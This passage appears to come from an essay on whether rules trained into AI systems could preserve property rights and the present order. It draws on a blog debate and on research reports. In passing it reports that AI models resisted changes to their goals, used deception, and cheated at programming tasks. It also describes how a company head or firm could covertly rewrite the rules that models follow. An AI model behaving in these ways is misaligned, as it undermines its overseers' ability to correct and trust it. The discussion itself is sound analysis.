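AI developers might also build in rules that a ruler could not override. In 2025 the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe and three co-authors proposed designing AI agents to refuse orders that break the law. Like a system that refuses to help with a coup, such an agent would refuse to seize property illegally, even if the owners could not harm it and it did not depend on them.

AI companies already train their systems to follow written rules. In the discussion under *on owning galaxies*, the blogger Scott Alexander argued that future systems would probably be told, much like a good remote worker, to serve their users, obey national law and defer to some kind of board. If the systems followed these instructions, the present order could carry on into a very different economy, and money would keep its value. He thought this would happen partly because the people in charge are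 rich, and partly because nobody would have time to redesign society.

The post's author answered that such rules were written for chatbots and may mean little to a system that acts on its own. The author also said that OpenAI's version tells its models not to act as enforcers of law or morality. A model that followed it strictly might refuse to steal a house but would not stop another machine from stealing it.

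Existing AI systems do not reliably follow their rules. Salib and Goldstein cite tests in which AI models resisted attempts to change their goals, and others in which models used deception when it served the goal they had been given. A commenter on *on owning galaxies* pointed out that models cheat at programming tasks, and took this as a sign that they had never absorbed the rules and would break them in new situations too. A model that cheats on a programming task takes nobody's property, but it puts its result ahead of a rule, so an owner whose land stood in the way of a larger task would have reason to worry.

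Another reader replied that models generally do follow the specification, and cheat at programming because their training has rewarded it. Alexander conceded that no known way of training AI yet works in every situation, but saw no reason to think rule-following was less likely than any other approach to eventually do so. Assadi was more confident, and told Filan that alignment was basically working.

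Better training might fix much of this, but it would not settle who decides what the training contains. A commenter on *on owning galaxies* described how the head of a company could keep the power to replace the published rules and use it at the last moment. Each step would look harmless, and the machines would then follow the new rules as faithfully as the old. A norm that machines learn in training can have its own effect on what they do, and may hold back thieves and even most officials, but it gives much less protection against the person who can rewrite it.

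Alexander thinks that person would have great difficulty acting alone, because he would have to replace the staff who train the models with people both loyal and extremely competent, and keep them quiet for months while they changed every important system. Alexander notes that members of past safety teams at OpenAI have quit, criticised its chief executive in public and founded competitors. Another commenter replied that a company as a whole might quietly train its systems to serve the company at everyone else's expense, which would not require a plot against colleagues.

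Machines could also guard property, not just respect it. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) considers how to keep order among distant space settlements, where news of a conquest might take millions of years to arrive and no government could punish it in time. Its answer is surveillance by superintelligent AI that travels with the settlers. Such a guard would keep order by force, like Hobbes's sovereign, and settlers would still depend on whoever had programmed it.

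Assadi expects the trained-in norms to drift. He thinks the first capable AIs will be fairly easy to align with their makers' wishes, but later generations, copied and modified many times by developers, may come to want other things. The property rights he proposes are meant to take over at that point. Alexander's safeguard would be weakening at the same time. It relies on human employees who might refuse to change the rules, and companies would need fewer of them as AI systems took over training their successors.
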